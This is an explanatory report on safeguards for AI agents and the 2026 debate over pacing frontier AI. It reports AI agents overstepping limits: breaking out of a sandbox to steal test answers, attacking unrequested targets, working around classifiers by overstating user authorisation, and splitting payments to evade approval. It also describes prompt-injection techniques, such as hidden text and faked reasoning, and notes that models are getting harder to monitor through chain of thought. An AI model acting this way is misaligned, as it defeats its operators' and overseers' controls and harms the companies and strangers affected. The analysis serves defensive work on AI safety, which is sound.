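# Whether guardrails, tighter permissions and third-party audits can make AI agents safe enough without slowing their deployment

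## AI agents, their risks, and the argument that safeguards can replace a slowdown

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step direction. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent with the right tools can send email, change files, run code or pay a supplier, and it continues until it finishes the job or something stops it. Its mistakes can therefore directly affect bank accounts and servers, and somebody has to undo them.

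By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had become the subject of a policy dispute. One side holds that automatic checks, narrower permissions and compulsory outside audits can reduce the risks enough to make a slowdown unnecessary. The other side wants the most capable models to improve more slowly until safety work catches up, and it includes the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, two of the companies that build those models. The two sides agree on more than this suggests, partly because they often mean different things by a slowdown.

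### How an agent works

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its suppliers' bills. The agent is built around a language model, which can only take in text and produce text. Small programs called tools search the mailbox, open attachments, look up purchase orders and schedule payments. The tools need credentials (passwords and access keys) to get into the company's mail and bank account. An ordinary program connects the model to the tools in a loop. It sends the model its task and a description of the tools, and the model replies with a request, such as to look up a certain purchase order. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which writes its next request. The loop might run five times for a simple bill and fifty times for a disputed one.

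The model can only write requests, so everything it does to the outside world goes through a program the company controls, where the company can add a check. This setup has a weakness, because the loop combines the company's instructions and a stranger's attachment into one stream of text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish which to follow.

Much of the vocabulary for discussing AI agents is older than the systems now in use. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency if it can achieve harder goals, operate in more complex environments, cope better with surprises and work longer without help. They thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could manage only a limited range of real tasks. They also distinguished between the developer, which trains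 the model, the deployer, which runs an agent built on it, and the user, who gives the agent a particular task. Their seven proposed practices included limiting the agent's actions, requiring approval for some of them, monitoring the agent automatically and keeping the ability to switch it off, but did not include outside audits.

It is hard to say how many agents are at work in late 2026. The most detailed numbers come from inside an AI company, which is a very unusual workplace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher's agents cost more than $600 a day in computing, and those of researchers at the 90th percentile cost more than $7,000. Even so, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases where an agent worked for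 four to eight hours and succeeded. Elsewhere, programmers seem to have gone furthest in adopting agents. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist whose team evaluates agents, wrote in September 2026 that many companies and teams now have AI write practically all their code, and that they ship software moderately faster, with no clear benefit yet to its users. Neither source measures how widely agents are used in hospitals, banks or accounts departments.

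### Four sources of harm

The simplest source of harm is an unintended mistake, as when the invoice agent pays a bill twice because it takes the supplier's reminder for a new one. Shavit and colleagues imagined a shopping assistant that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. They noted that the developer could have prevented this by training a more reliable model, the deployer by requiring approval for purchases, the user by withholding the credit card, and the airline by asking for a human's consent. Because each party can blame the others, the researchers wanted at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

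An outsider can also manipulate the agent, usually through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. For example, a fraudster might send a bill with a line in tiny white type saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. Nobody inside the company has done anything wrong, and the agent may handle every other bill that day as its developer intended.

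Misuse is different because the user intends the harm. For example, a clerk might tell an agent to register a fake supplier and then pay it. Each step looks like ordinary office work, and only someone who knows the suppliers could tell that something is wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that whether a capability does harm depends on context, which the model often lacks. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

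Finally, an agent may work around a restriction to finish its task. Suppose the company requires a manager's signature on payments above $5,000, and the agent, faced with a $12,000 bill and an absent manager, splits it into three payments below the limit. With no attacker or dishonest user involved, this would have counted as a failure in the 2023 scheme of failures, vulnerabilities and abuses. However, a decent check will catch most honest mistakes, while a workaround is meant to get past the check, and a more capable model will be better at finding one. In the best-known case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models under test broke out of their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

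In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects the line between misuse and autonomous misbehaviour to blur, because an agent trained and told to do damage is likely to go further than its operator intended.

### Three safeguards, and the cost of having none

A guardrail is an automatic check that can block, change or flag what an agent reads, writes or does. A permission is a rule, enforced outside the model, on which data, tools and actions an agent can use. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines a system or company against stated criteria. For the invoice agent, a guardrail might hold every payment to a bank account the company has never paid before. A permission might deny the agent a login to the payroll system, following the principle of least privilege, which is to give an agent only the access its current task needs. An auditor might send in fifty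 fraudulent bills and count how many the agent pays. The audit can show whether the guardrail and permissions work, but it doesn't stop payments itself, so its value also depends on what the company does about the results.

To compare safeguards the invoice agent needs numbers, and these are pure invention. It takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 5 would do harm if carried out, at an average loss of $2,000 each. With no safeguards the company loses

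5 × $2,000 = $10,000 a day.

That averages one dollar per action across all 10,000 actions. A check that costs more than a dollar each time, in computing, staff time or delay, therefore loses the company money even if it catches every harmful action. Harmful actions are also rare, one in every 2,000, so nearly all the actions a check examines are ones it should allow.

But a daily average doesn't show how large the individual losses are. Five $2,000 mistakes a day cost $3.65 million a year. A single $3.65 million fraud in a year with no other losses gives the same average, but a company that could absorb the small mistakes might not survive the fraud.

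### The calibration argument

Several people have made something close to the calibration argument, which holds that safeguards matched to risk can make agents safe enough without slowing deployment. In a Newsweek opinion piece, *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, Wray (2026) rejects indiscriminate limits on AI capabilities and asks for boundaries on what systems may do, where they may operate and how much autonomy they get. As evidence of urgency, Wray cites a count of AI incidents from Stanford University's AI Index, which rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. But the count covers AI of every kind, and it would rise with wider use and more diligent reporting even if each system were as safe as before.

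Spelled out, the calibration argument needs five premises.

1. Most of the harm passes through actions that somebody can identify.
2. Software or people can check those actions or limit them.
3. Outsiders can verify that a company really does so.
4. The cost in speed is small.
5. The harm that remains is tolerable.

The premise that harm passes through identifiable actions seems plausible for payments, because companies know the channels through which money leaves. It is weaker when an agent writes a subtly wrong summary and a manager acts on it, or when a user splits a malicious job into innocent-looking pieces. The premise should be tested against real incidents, by checking whether the damage in each went through a step that anyone had thought to monitor.

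We can measure how well checks and limits work. A guardrail has a miss rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through, and a false-block rate, the share of harmless actions it stops. Testers can attack a sandbox to see if it holds. Human approval depends on how carefully people review an agent's actions, and Narayanan and Kapoor are pessimistic about requiring it for every action. They think that in most settings, either the reviewer will start approving actions without really checking them or the firm will lose out to a less careful rival. Safety also depends on whether a single fault can defeat several safeguards at once.

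The evidence on outside verification covers what auditors get to see, what they have found so far and what the law requires companies to show them. An older case from the same essay suggests why verification is difficult. A tool for predicting sepsis from the medical software company Epic looked accurate when Epic validated it, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. An auditor who only repeated Epic's test would have passed the tool, because one of the inputs in testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, which in effect gave away the answer.

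Safeguards can add seconds to each of an agent's actions, hours to staff workloads, and months to the time before a launch. A firm can measure all of these, but it has to say what it is comparing them with. A week's delay is trivial for a hospital system that takes two years to install, but substantial for a coding tool that its maker updates every month.

Measurement alone cannot settle the last premise. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. For the invoice agent, it is a sum of money that would be lost mostly by the company that chose to use the agent. For an agent that can break into other people's computers, the risk falls on strangers and may have no obvious limit. The argument holds for a given agent only if all five premises are true of that agent, so it can be sound for accounts departments but fail for AI laboratories.

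### The case against slowing down

Kumar (2026) argues against pacing AI development in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, which TIME published on 28 September. Ravi Kumar S is chief executive of Cognizant, an IT services company with 350,000 staff and $20 billion in annual revenue, according to the author note to Kumar and Roberts (2026), in *The $6 trillion reinvention*. He has a large commercial interest in the question, which does not make him wrong but should be disclosed alongside his argument. On an earnings call a month after the TIME essay, he described agentic AI as the biggest opportunity in business computing since digitization, and Cognizant's growth areas around it as worth billions of dollars, as Gandharv (2026) reported in *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*.

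Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for relying on safeguards instead of a slowdown. They think AI will turn out like electricity or the internet, transformative over decades and controllable by familiar means. Their central claim is that AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment, so the speed at which laboratories improve their methods matters much less than people suppose. For control they look to engineering and computer security: monitoring, auditing, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a threshold, least privilege, and designs that make actions reversible. They expect market forces to provide much of this control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to fill the gaps. They cite self-driving cars, where Cruise pushed ahead aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.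 They argue that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology.

This strongly supports the first two premises of the calibration argument, but it is odd support for the premise about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor are calm about AI partly because they think its spread through risky work is already slowed by what they call "extremely strong safety-related speed limits", many of which regulators enforce. Someone who wants to remove those limits to deploy agents faster cannot also rely on their reasons for calm. They also list ways they might be wrong, including competition fierce enough to override caution and an obscure deployer whose agent escapes and copies itself. More recently, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement,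 in which AI systems build their own successors.

The US administration objects to a slowdown because of competition with China, not because of any view on whether safeguards work. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who argued in September that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. This argument has force against one country stopping alone, but much less against an agreement that binds both. The prospects for such an agreement looked poor that month, as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic". Washington has not consistently favored speed, either. Over the summer, Nolan reported, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with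 export controls, and OpenAI had to delay and divide up the release of another after officials examined its capabilities.

### The case for pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development or release of more capable AI. The term became popular with "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July 2026 that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed by the next day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic,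 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though they included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Advocates of a slowdown appeal to government because no laboratory wants to slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explained that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company or country that slows down alone risks losing its position to the rest.

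By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted to go beyond preparation and start slowing the improvement of models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast runs to September 2027 at the latest, and nothing has yet confirmed or refuted it. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, moves on to common limits among companies in democratic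 countries, and ends with an attempt at a global agreement.

Amodei also answered the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the time a pause provided. He grants that this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people. Today's models do show it, so researchers can study it, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called an outright pause "infeasible and undesirable".

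Pachocki reaches a similar conclusion because of the limits of monitoring. To catch misbehaviour, OpenAI has mainly counted on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. He says this is becoming less reliable because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any down. He believes that no laboratory has solved alignment (getting a model to do what people would want of it) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also gives the strongest argument against his position, which is that defenders will need very capable AI to protect against other people's. Kahn called this circular, since the remedy for powerful AI is then more powerful AI. There is at least a real tension here, and Pachocki's answer is to base the pace of scaling on confidence in safety, with compulsory safety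 standards that third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

Advocates of pacing want audits too, but they doubt that audits and guardrails can keep up if models keep improving at the present rate. Some would go much further than Amodei. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, in a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), called coordinated pacing "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible and thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years.

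Critics also question the AI companies' motives, but both sides of the debate have money at stake, so motives are weak evidence of who is right. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, granted that the leading companies may be sincere but observed that a slower frontier would also benefit them strategically. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits, even though its chief scientist recommends such audits.

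### Slowing deployment and slowing development

Slowing deployment, for example by making hospitals wait six months before they can use an agent, is different from slowing development, as when a laboratory trains its next model six months later. Either can happen without the other, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Most people who signed the July statement want AI to spread widely through medicine and science, according to Mowshowitz's follow-up, *The Pacing of the Frontier*. One of them, Dean Ball of OpenAI, says there that the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it is today. Because the calibration argument is about deployment, it could be entirely right about the invoice agent even if Amodei is entirely right about frontier development.

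The separation between development and deployment does not hold inside the laboratories, where agents now do much of the research. Developing the next model means deploying the current one, often with access to powerful computers and before any customer has seen it. The Hugging Face break-in started in an internal test, so a policy limited to released products would not have covered it. Narayanan has come to share some of this concern. He thinks people keep control as long as they can step in at enough points in the process, and that regulators would do better to target a fully closed loop of self-improvement than to limit computing power.

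Model development also affects how well deployers can test their safeguards. The company with the invoice agent tests its guardrails against one model. When the developer replaces that model with a more capable one, the old results no longer show whether the agent can get past the check by persuasion or avoid it altogether, so someone has to repeat the tests. If new models arrive faster than testers can work, the company must either delay the upgrade or rely on a safeguard that nobody has tested on the new model.

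## Automatic checks on what an agent reads and does (guardrails)

A company can put guardrails in the loop between an agent's model and its tools to check the text that goes into the model, the request that comes out, the result of running that request, and the record of the whole job. These guardrails catch a great deal, but how much depends heavily on whether somebody is trying to get past them and how many times that person can try.

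### One fraudulent bill, from inbox to payment

Suppose the fraudster's $4,000 bill, with its line in tiny white type, arrives in the name of a real supplier. The line contains a new account number and an instruction for the agent to update the supplier's record before paying.

The first check is a program that extracts the bill's text and looks for signs of an attack before the model sees it. The program could drop any text too small or too pale for a person to read, which would be enough to stop this fraudster. It could also use a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to estimate how likely the bill is to contain instructions meant for an AI. But genuine suppliers also change banks, and their bills contain payment instructions, so a screen strict enough to stop every fraudulent change of bank details would stop many honest ones too.

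If the line gets through, the next obstacle is the model's own training. Developers expose models to attacks during training and reward them for ignoring the planted instructions. OpenAI, for example, built a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, then trained GPT-5.6 on the prompt injections it generated. Such training makes a model more likely to refuse planted instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will. This trained tendency isn't strictly a guardrail, because it is inside the model, where the company using the agent can't read or adjust it, but much of the published testing measures it.

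Suppose the model is tricked into requesting a $4,000 payment to the new account. Before running the request, the program can compare the account number with the one in the supplier's record and hold the payment if they differ. The check doesn't use the bill's text, so it works however persuasive the bill is. But the white line also included an instruction to update the supplier's record first, and if the agent has done so, the numbers match and the payment goes through. The check is therefore only as reliable as the permissions that control who can edit supplier records.

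The program can check what a tool returns. A document or web page may contain planted text, and a database may return private details that should not be passed on. But filters on these results need exceptions. A developer of a banking agent, interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), pointed out that customers may have a good reason to see sensitive details such as a transaction ID.

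A monitor that reads an agent's whole run can detect patterns that look normal one step at a time, such as a change of bank details followed a second later by a payment to the new account, or the $12,000 bill split to stay below the approval limit. But much monitoring happens after the event, when the company can only try to recall the money. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this kind of monitoring separately from measures that block an action.

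The largest developers already use monitoring widely. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, which takes significant computing power according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When Anthropic monitored its own staff's agents, it found Claude Mythos 5.1 occasionally working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, puts these and a few similar cases at fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored. That figure includes only cases the monitor recognised, so the true rate could be higher. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, as OpenAI found with Astra and Anthropic suspects of Mythos 5.1.

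### Fixed rules and checks made by another model

Some of these checks are fixed rules written in ordinary code, and others rely on a second AI model. This difference matters more than when in the agent's loop a check runs.

A fixed rule gives the same result every time. If the rule is to hold any payment to an account the company has never paid before, no wording in the bill can override it. But a rule can check only for what somebody has defined in advance, such as an amount, an account number or a recipient. This rule will hold the first payment to every genuine new supplier. It will also let the agent pay a known supplier twice for the same goods if the reminder has a different reference number from the original bill.

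Writing good rules is hard because the right rule depends on the user and the situation. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that blocks an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. This rule is too strict for someone booking through a small specialist travel company, and too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share their passport details. They reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set limits on their agents. None fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and enforcement that gives the same result every time.

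An AI check can handle cases that nobody defined in advance. It can compare the bill, the reminder and the payment request and detect that they concern the same delivery, or that a supplier in Leeds has no obvious reason to bank in another country. It can do this in any language and for kinds of bill it has never seen. However, its answers can vary between runs, and it reads text that the attacker wrote, so an attacker who can manipulate the agent can try to manipulate the check too. Having a model write the enforcement code doesn't fully solve this. Michael and Roesner point out that this model is still open to prompt injection and is difficult to shield from untrusted text.

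Attackers who adapt to the defence they meet have defeated many published defences, and Michael and Roesner consider AI guardrails in general vulnerable to them. For payments, then, a company would do well to use fixed rules wherever it can define the harm and keep AI checks for the rest. Fixed rules are harder to apply to an agent that writes software or answers open-ended questions, so its owner has to rely more on AI checks. Some companies also use AI checks in place of human approval.

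### Misses, false blocks and why most alarms are false

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Because the numbers of harmful and harmless actions are so different, the same percentage can represent far more errors of one kind than the other.

Assume that the invoice agent's guardrail has a miss rate of 17% and a false-block rate of 0.4%. On an average day, with 5 harmful actions among 10,000, it produces these results:

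| | Actions | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 4.15 | 0.85 |
| Harmless | 9,995 | 39.98 | 9,955.02 |
| All | 10,000 | 44.13 | 9,955.87 |

The average daily loss falls from $10,000 to 0.85 × $2,000 = $1,700. That is a large saving, and it leaves up to $8,300 a day to pay for the check and the disruption it causes. Yet of the 44 alarms, only about 4 are real:

4.15 ÷ 44.13 ≈ 9.4%.

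False blocks outnumber correct ones because the 0.4% false-block rate applies to 9,995 actions, while the 83% success rate applies to only 5. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, because even a good test can produce more false positives than true ones.

Better detection barely helps with this. If the check caught all 5 harmful actions, the share of alarms that were real would rise only to about 11%. Cutting the false-block rate to a tenth, 0.04%, would raise it to about 51%. The share would also reach about 51% with the same check if there were 50 harmful actions a day instead of 5. The reliability of an alarm therefore depends on how often harmful actions occur as well as on the guardrail, so a demonstration can easily mislead a buyer. If a vendor tested this same check on examples, half of which were attacks, more than 99% of its alarms would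 be real.

False alarms tempt people to weaken a check. Someone who reviews 44 held payments a day and finds that 40 are fine will be tempted to release the next one without much thought, and a manager who hears complaints from unpaid suppliers will be tempted to loosen the check. Most AI checks can be loosened because they produce a score, and the company chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more honest work. Anthropic chose to be cautious with Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says the model's classifiers against dangerous cybersecurity work still block some harmless requests because the company wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. They block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but trigger more often than those of the less capable Opus 5.

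The calculation also treats all harmful actions as equally costly and equally likely to get past the guardrail. If clever frauds cost more than honest mistakes and pass the check more often, a guardrail that stops 83% of harmful actions could prevent a much smaller share of the financial losses. A company should therefore measure separately how often the guardrail misses actions that would cause losses the company could not absorb.

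### What attackers have achieved in tests

Researchers know most about how well agents resist prompt injection, because they can produce attacks in bulk and count the successes. In an early large test in March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI invited the public to attack 22 leading models in 44 simulated jobs, in fields such as finance, healthcare and customer support. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that they made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model showed every kind of misbehaviour tested at least once.

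Participants could attack directly, by typing to the agent as its user, or indirectly, by planting instructions in something the agent would read. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%. This is a concern for an accounts department whose agent reads strangers' documents all day.

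Some of the successful attacks were simple. In one scenario, a shopping agent had to refuse to buy a gun for a user identified as 14 years old. Attackers added text that imitated the model's own private reasoning and ended by approving the purchase, so the model treated the question as already settled. Other attackers pretended that a new session had begun with different rules. Successful attacks often worked on several models with little or no change, especially on models from the same developer, so using closely related models as both the agent and its check is a concern.

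The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single try produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, the figure approached 100% for most models. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

The newest models do far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios against a web-browsing agent running Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. That result came from Anthropic's own software. On a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8, released in May. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect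 injection.

OpenAI's figures show the same gap between direct and indirect attacks that appeared in 2025, but with much lower failure rates. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports robustness scores from OpenAI's October tests that imply failure rates of about 0.01% and 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol. These are averages over attacks in OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure a company's own chance of a break-in, which also depends on who attacks it and how often.

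Added guardrails account for part of the progress, and how much depends on the agent's job. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browsing agent built on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time per attempt without them and 0.5% with them. An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking was much harder to protect. With an earlier model, Opus 4.6, an attacker given 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of getting through at least once without safeguards and a 57.1% chance with them. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February system card, which is the source for both Opus 4.6 results. A model's attack success rate can therefore vary widely with the job, so a single figure can be misleading.

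The best numbers call for caution. OpenAI measured direct attacks on GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, the same automated attacker whose output it had used to train the model, so the result partly measures how well that training worked. GPT-Red is still a strong attacker. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a later public competition on indirect injection, with participation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in the UK and US. When OpenAI rebuilt that test, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human participants in 13%, IT Brief UK reports. Low success rates for human attackers may therefore be a poor guide to what an automated one could do. Imitating the model's reasoning, a trick known since 2025, also remained a problem. OpenAI said only that the trick's success rate had dropped from over 95% against GPT-5.1 to under 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

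Outside testers still find attacks that work. The security firm PromptArmor tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and looks for serious consequences such as stolen data or ransomware. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider it tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A working attack is evidence of a weakness even though PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and gains from alarming results, just as developers gain from reassuring ones.

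These tests don't measure how often an agent pays the same bill twice when no attacker is involved. A low attack success rate also doesn't show that a guardrail is usable, since one that blocked everything would have a rate of zero. To fill in the table for the invoice agent, a company would have to measure on its own bills how often the agent makes mistakes without being attacked and how often the guardrail wrongly blocks it.

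### Repeated attempts

A fraudster who fails with one bill can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the attacker gets through at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows this probability for several of the rates above and for the invoice agent's guardrail.

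| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Opus 4.8 browsing agent, with safeguards) | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, indirect attacks) | 25.3% | 94.6% |
| 17% (invoice agent's guardrail, assumed) | 84.5% | over 99.9% |

At a 2.87% success rate per attempt, an attacker needs 24 tries to have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The earlier estimate that 0.85 harmful actions a day would get past the invoice agent's guardrail assumed a steady 5 harmful actions a day. But bills cost almost nothing to send, and a fraudster who discovers that one in six gets through has good reason to send more.

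Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's predictions can be well off. In a Gray Swan test, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, and 99% for a hundred, which is much too high.

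The likely reason is that some situations are far harder to attack than others. If no attack ever worked in half of the test scenarios, and each attempt in the other half succeeded 9.4% of the time, the average success rate for a first attempt would still be 4.7%. But even a thousand attempts could never break more than half the scenarios. For a company whose agent is in the vulnerable half, at least one of a hundred attempts is almost certain to succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts, because *p* then rises with every try.

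A company can reduce *n*, for example by holding everything from a sender after two blocked bills, or by having a person look into each cluster of alarms instead of treating every bill separately. That helps against a fraudster who keeps using the same identity, but it does little against one who sends a single bill to each of a thousand companies. At a success rate of 0.5%, about five of them would pay. For that reason, many security researchers prefer designs that limit the damage when an attacker fools the model.

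### What developers know about their own checks

The calculations above require a miss rate and a false-block rate, and many teams that build agents don't have them. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, for about an hour each. All had worked on the risks of agents that customers or staff use. Each developer chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the team's controls for both.

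Fourteen developers described checks on whether the agent had done its task correctly, often run by a second AI model, and eleven filtered the agent's inputs or outputs. It was harder to tell whether these controls were good enough. Ten developers had trouble assessing the risks, usually because they lacked examples with known right answers. One, who worked on a legal and compliance agent, said there was almost no way to mark an answer as correct or incorrect. Another could not get enough test cases from a client. Thirteen said the field was too new to have mature controls.

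Seventeen of the 35 worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because they also ran on AI. One developer complained that with such a check "you are introducing another point of failure". Another had built a validator, a second agent that checks whether the first agent's explanation fits the steps it recommends. That developer admitted that the validator had not been trained in the subject and could not always determine whether the two matched.

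These are reports from one company, and they don't show that all 35 developers knew little about their guardrails. But the study included only people with experience of tackling these risks, so teams elsewhere may well know less. The developers also explained why the gap persists. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work that controls require, which continues after launch as new prompt injections appear. Twelve said controls could make the agent perform worse. Nine had put off some of the work under time pressure, in some cases because products or models changed faster than the team could evaluate new safeguards.

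## Limits on what an agent can reach (permissions)

A guardrail has to recognise harm every time, and an attacker who can keep trying will probably find something it misses. Tighter permissions remove the agent's ability to do the harm. If the invoice agent has no login to the payroll system, it cannot change anyone's salary, however many bills a fraudster sends and however persuasive they are.

The limit also holds when there is no attacker and the model makes a mistake, or tries to get around a rule to finish its job. But this works only if enforcement doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. An instruction to stay out of payroll isn't enough, because the model can disregard it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For payments, the control could be at the bank, which can refuse a transfer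 no matter which program requests it.

OpenAI's guide for security chiefs also has a useful measure of how much an agent is trusted with, called the "maximum completed effect". This is the most serious thing the agent can do before an independent person or system has to make another decision. For an invoice agent with an unrestricted bank login, that is emptying the account.

### The main kinds of limit

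The simplest way to limit an agent is to restrict which tools it has. The invoice agent doesn't need a web browser or a command line, and if the company never connects them, the model can't use them.

A company can also let an agent read something without letting it write. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) describes a hospital's diagnostic agent that can read patient records but can't alter them or issue prescriptions, and whose access keys work only on data that doesn't identify the patients. Read-only access to supplier records would close the gap in the invoice agent's account-number check, because the fraudster's white text could no longer get the agent to change the record before the check.

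An agent's credentials should expire. OpenAI recommends giving an agent a token (a digital pass) for each task and having its software exchange that token for narrower ones, each of which works for a short time on a single resource. A thief gets much less from one of these narrower tokens than from a permanent password. Cutting off an agent still takes two steps, because stopping the agent may not cancel a token that another service already holds, and cancelling the token doesn't stop work already under way.

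Each agent also needs its own identity. If the invoice agent logs in as the accounts manager, the bank's records show the manager making every payment, and nobody can lock out the agent without locking out the manager too.

Network limits control where an agent can connect. The strictest kind is an allowlist, which lets the agent reach only listed addresses, such as the company's mail server and bank. A sandbox restricts the agent's whole computing environment. The agent's program runs inside it, and the operating system refuses requests for files or connections outside. Sandboxes are particularly useful for coding agents, because nobody can list in advance every command such an agent will need. They can also save developers from having to approve each command. If the company deletes the sandbox after each job, nothing an attacker planted there remains for the next one.

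Backups can make the damage an agent does temporary, provided that the agent can't delete them too. But some actions can't be undone. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that customer back. Leaked data is even harder to recover, so a company has to prevent leaks.

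### What a $500 cap does

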